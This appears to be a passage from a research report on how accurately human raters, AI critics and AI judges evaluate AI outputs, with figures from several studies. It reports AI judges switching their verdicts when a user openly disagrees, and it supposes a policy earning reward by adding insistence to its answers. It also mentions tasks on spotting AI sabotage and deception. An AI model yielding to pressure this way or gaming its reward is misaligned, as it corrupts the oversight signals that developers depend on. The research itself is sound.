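Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured the two kinds of mistake separately. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports but that the researchers had prepared. Each person saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, of which four had a wrong figure and three had a right one.

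People who spent longer on the task approved fewer wrong figures but also rejected more right ones, so both FPR and TPR were lower. Slower participants were somewhat more accurate in a regression that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and attitude to AI, but the raw correlation between time and accuracy was below 0.04. Participants chose their own pace, so the result doesn't show that making hurried raters slow down would help.

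Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. This group rejected fewer figures, both correct and incorrect, but its accuracy differed from the other group's by only two points, so the extra work mainly changed response bias. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. Attitudes mattered more. People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they raised more false alarms.

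Accuracy varied most with what a rater needed to know. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong place in the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the reporting rules, even though the rules were on every screen. One figure was correct for a technical reason that few people knew, and only 21% accepted it. If these two results describe how people handle technical cases, they approve 21% of right figures and 69% of wrong ones, which gives a J of −0.48. That number comes from very few tables, but it shows how a lack of knowledge can make ratings misleading rather than just noisy.

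Using specialists as raters may be only a partial remedy, because their knowledge can be too narrow for the task. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code written by ChatGPT. They spent about 50 minutes on each review but still missed many bugs, partly because they didn't know the software libraries the code used. Neither study gave the same items to experts and ordinary raters, so they don't measure how much an expert adds.

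### Evidence without a verdict

A rater who lacks knowledge may be able to look it up. *Human-AI Complementarity*, from Google DeepMind, tested which kinds of help make this easier. Raters judged whether single sentences from chatbot answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker first searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers then showed different parts of this output to different groups of about 72 raters. The table covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident.

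| What raters saw | Accuracy where the fact-checker was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse than with no help |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Worse than with no help |

Quotations were the only form of help that clearly raised raters' overall accuracy. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped more when the fact-checker was right, but it lowered accuracy when the fact-checker was wrong, which cancelled the benefit. Raters who saw two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, did about as well as raters with no help.

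Raters who partly copy an AI fact-checker's verdict make their mistakes on the same sentences as the fact-checker. A reward model trained on their ratings would then learn the fact-checker's errors as if people had independently confirmed them. The paper groups its results by whether the fact-checker was right, rather than by whether the sentence was accurate, so the results don't show how the quotations affected TPR and FPR.

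The benefit of the quotations also disappeared as raters gained experience. In the first round, unaided raters were right 75.1% of the time over all 1,918 sentences, while raters from the same pool reached 82.7% in a later round. By then, quotations no longer made a clear difference on the difficult sentences, and showing raters the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help. A developer who tests a form of assistance on new raters may therefore need to retest it a few months later.

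Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found similar over-reliance when they showed people GPT-5-mini's top two answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 questions where the model was unsure, this help raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could easily be chance.

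Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Beck and colleagues tested whether a first impression of the AI would last longer. They made its first three figures either all right or all wrong, but this had no clear effect on how people treated the next seven. The order of suggestions within a question may therefore matter more than the assistant's early record, although the two studies used very different tasks.

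### Narrower questions

Xu and colleagues also tried having GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, about nine on average. The model answered these, passed the ones where its confidence was low to people, and then combined all the answers into a final one.

Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long passages and by 10 points on factual questions that required a web search. It fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. Each of these figures probably comes from only 10 to 20 test questions, so the exact sizes are unreliable.

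The results on deception are more informative because the researchers could see why the method failed. People had to decide whether an AI system or a person was behaving deceptively, and splitting the question did not help on any of the three datasets. The model had divided up the topic of the conversation instead of the question about deception. If the conversation was about gardening, for instance, people received questions about gardening advice but none about whether the adviser was trying to mislead anyone.

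Whoever divides the task therefore decides which errors raters can find. Fixed questions written by the developer would avoid this failure, as in OpenAI's earlier instructions to score a summary's accuracy and coherence separately. But raters using them would still miss any kind of error the developer hadn't anticipated.

### Critiques written by a model

A critique draws the rater's attention to a specific possible mistake. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues extended the idea with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained with RLHF to find faults in code. To create test cases with known answers, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written and describe each one.

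CriticGPT found many more of these bugs than contractors working alone. Contractors who started from its critique wrote more complete reviews than unaided contractors. Their reviews included trivial complaints and invented bugs more often than those of unaided contractors, but less often than CriticGPT's own. The researchers graded the reviews on seven-point scales, so the experiment doesn't give a TPR or FPR for approving programs.

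Critiques can be worth using even if they lead raters to reject more good outputs. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of 100 outputs have a serious flaw. An unaided rater approves 95% of the good outputs and 50% of the flawed ones. With critiques, the rater approves 85% of the good outputs and 20% of the flawed ones.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs approved (of 10) | 5 | 2 |
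| Good outputs rejected (of 90) | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Accuracy | 90.5% | 84.5% |
| J | 0.45 | 0.65 |

Accuracy falls because good outputs are so common, but the gap between approval rates for good and bad outputs grows, and that gap matters more to a developer who trains on approvals. The advantage would disappear if the good outputs that raters wrongly rejected were mostly of one kind, such as answers that use an unfamiliar but valid method, because training would then make that kind rarer.

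In another test, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of the supposedly flawless answers. The difference may overstate the benefit, because the 24% figure covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged, and some reviewers may have trusted its critiques too readily.

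Newer models still produce many false alarms. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), five language models reviewed claims that contained known flaws. One of the researchers read 100 of the reviews and found that all of them objected to something, but 44 identified the real flaw and 56 raised only other objections. If a model criticises everything, a rater learns nothing from the fact that it objected and has to judge whether the objection is sound.

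*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports more optimistic results. GPT-5.4 checked other models' critiques and agreed with 88% to 96% of their verdicts, even when the critic could answer few of the questions itself. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but 95.3% of its critiques passed GPT-5.4's check. High agreement is easier to reach if most of the answers under review are wrong, since a critic that always objects would then usually be right. No people checked the verdicts in that comparison.

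Raters also can't rely on a critic's severity labels to tell which of its findings are real. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), models reviewing another model's work labelled 70.0% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 54.7% of their false alarms, which gives the labels a J of only 0.15. Some of those false alarms may have been real defects, because the scoring counted reports of older problems in the material as reviewer errors.

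If several raters read the same critique, they may agree more without being more accurate. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people working from an AI critique of a research paper rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to show that the critique caused the closer agreement. A developer could test for this effect by giving raters different critiques of the same output.

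None of these experiments trained a policy on the assisted ratings. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but warned that critics might add consistent biases.

### AI judges and people on the same items

Many developers have an AI model rate outputs instead of helping people do it. This often improves accuracy on questions with known answers. The DeepMind fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for single raters and 80.6% for a majority vote of several raters.

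Xu and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini with members of the public on a wider range of tasks. Both answered the questions directly, so the results measure the knowledge a rater would need, not how well they rate.

| Task | Majority of people | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| Facts that require a web search | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| Questions about long passages | 61.1% | 80.6% |
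| Graduate-level science | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Spotting sabotage by an AI agent | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Spotting a hidden agenda | 83.3% | 81.7% |

GPT-5-mini was not among the strongest models even when the study appeared, so newer models would probably widen most of these gaps. Specialists might narrow the gap in science. GPT-5-mini may have seen some of the public test questions during training.

People can still improve accuracy if they are right where the model is wrong. The DeepMind researchers used the AI verdict when the fact-checker was confident and a majority vote of people for the other 280 sentences. This raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the people also saw the quotations. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points from a similar scheme. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions in that study, but the model's confidence poorly predicted which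 questions those were, and on the deception tasks it didn't predict them at all.

Where there is no answer key, researchers usually compare AI judges with human preferences. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), three AI judges, taken together, preferred a larger Llama model's answer to a smaller one's on 66 of 100 prompts, while human annotators preferred it on 63. But the judges and annotators disagreed on 26 of the prompts, which comparing only overall win rates would not show.

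AI judges have response biases too. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) found that an AI judge agreed with people 63.0% of the time when the answer people preferred came first and 69.3% when it came second, so the judge slightly favoured the second position. Shuffling the order corrects for this bias, as it does with human raters.

*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 was lenient, approving 43% of the items that most human annotators had rejected. Adding one sentence asking for more conservative judgments raised its kappa with the human majority from 0.40 to 0.48, and the newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.59. The annotators' own agreement was 0.72. Kappa can rise merely because a judge becomes stricter, so these figures don't show whether the extra sentence improved discrimination. The change in true positive rate would help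 settle that.

People and AI judges may also favour different features. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) compared how well they found usability problems in screenshots. Human inspectors had false-positive rates of 0% to 14%, while Gemini had 17% and ChatGPT 18%. People's false alarms sometimes came from wanting features that the task didn't require, whereas Gemini reported alignment faults that weren't there.

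Another bias is that models prefer their own outputs, according to a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues described in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026). This bias has no close equivalent in ordinary human rating work, where people seldom judge their own writing. The preference is often justified, because stronger models both write and judge better, but it does harm on questions that the judge itself gets wrong.

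Replacing a workforce of raters with one AI judge also removes the variety that lets some biases offset each other. Running the same judge 50 times, as the DeepMind researchers did with their fact-checker, doesn't restore that variety.

### Fifteen judges under pressure

Wu, who secretly swapped people's chosen responses, also tested whether AI judges would notice a similar trick. Fifteen models from eight providers each compared 200 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF and explained their choices. Most of the models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were smaller or older than the leading ones of late 2026. Wu then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate.

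Nine of the fifteen models almost always objected, accepting the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. Unlike the people in the earlier experiment, the models could look back at their original choice and reasoning, which were still in the conversation.

To see how much this mattered, Wu ran another version in which the models gave only their choice, with no reasons. Four models accepted the false statement significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six still objected almost every time, so they didn't depend on having their own explanation to check.

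Open disagreement had a much stronger effect. Wu correctly stated the model's choice, then wrote that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median judge switched in 91.4% of cases, based on thirteen judges because a coding error had spoiled this condition for the other two. Evidently, a judge can detect a false record of its choice and still change that choice when someone openly disagrees.

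Switching isn't always a mistake, since a judge with a weak preference might reasonably defer to the person it works for, and the pairs had no answer key. Wu always argued against the judge's choice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the judges yielded more often to good objections than to bad ones. A test with known answers could measure this difference as a J, as with the reward models that sided with right and wrong users.

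Ordinarily, nobody argues with an AI judge after it chooses. The result matters most where a judge sees someone's opinion, for example in a conversation between a user and a chatbot or in an answer whose writer insists it is correct. A policy trained against such a judge could earn reward by adding similar insistence to its answers, although Wu didn't test this.

### Fewer careful ratings or many quick ones

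Human ratings are expensive even when raters get no extra time and are not experts. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the price of a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000, with the data delivered over roughly six weeks. Developers often throw away much of the first batches as poor quality. Many new teams avoid the cost by using AI feedback or existing reward models.

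If errors are random, the earlier formula for label noise implies that the evidence from an hour of rating is proportional to the number of ratings times J², where J is twice the accuracy minus 1. A rater who takes twice as long on each rating must therefore raise J by a factor of about 1.4 to provide the same evidence per hour, for example by improving from 75% accuracy to 85%.

The DeepMind data allow a rough comparison of quick and slow rating. In the first round, raters were 75.1% accurate and completed about 25 ratings an hour. In the last round, unaided raters were 82.7% accurate, and the average speed across that round's four groups was 13 ratings an hour. Multiplying each speed by J² gives the quick round a slight advantage, with the equivalent of 6.4 error-free ratings an hour compared with 5.6 for the slow one.

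The slow raters look better on a different calculation. A single rating from the last round was more accurate than a majority vote of about five quick raters, and took less than five minutes of paid time, compared with about 13 for the vote. The vote was right 80.6% of the time. It would have been right about 90% of the time if the raters' errors had been independent, so on some sentences most raters must have been wrong or close to guessing.

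The researchers didn't assign raters to work at different speeds, and raters in the last round had more practice as well as working more slowly, so the study wasn't an experiment on how to spend a budget. But the two calculations show that quick ratings are good value when each rater makes different mistakes and the developer spreads the ratings over many outputs, and poor value when raters all make the same mistake.

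Some developers keep only the ratings they trust most. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. If their preferences were fixed and their mistakes random, they chose wrongly about 20% of the time in each session. Choices marked "slightly better" were the least consistent, so the researchers tested their models only on those marked "much better". A reward model is likely to look more accurate on such a test than on everyday pairs, where the two responses are closer in quality.

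If raters save careful work for doubtful items, they don't have to do everything at one speed. *ACT as Human* (2025) compared ways to choose which image labels people should re-check, with the same number of checks for each. On one set of about 50,000 images, random selection sent 4,866 checks to labels that were already right. That number fell to 2,805 when GPT-4o chose the labels, and to 2,692 with the best of the other models.

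The DeepMind scheme does something similar for ratings. A developer who sends people only 280 of 1,918 sentences could give each one nearly seven times as much human attention with the same total effort. Neither method finds errors that the AI model makes with confidence. To catch those, a developer would also need careful ratings of a random sample, including outputs that the model and the quick raters both approve.
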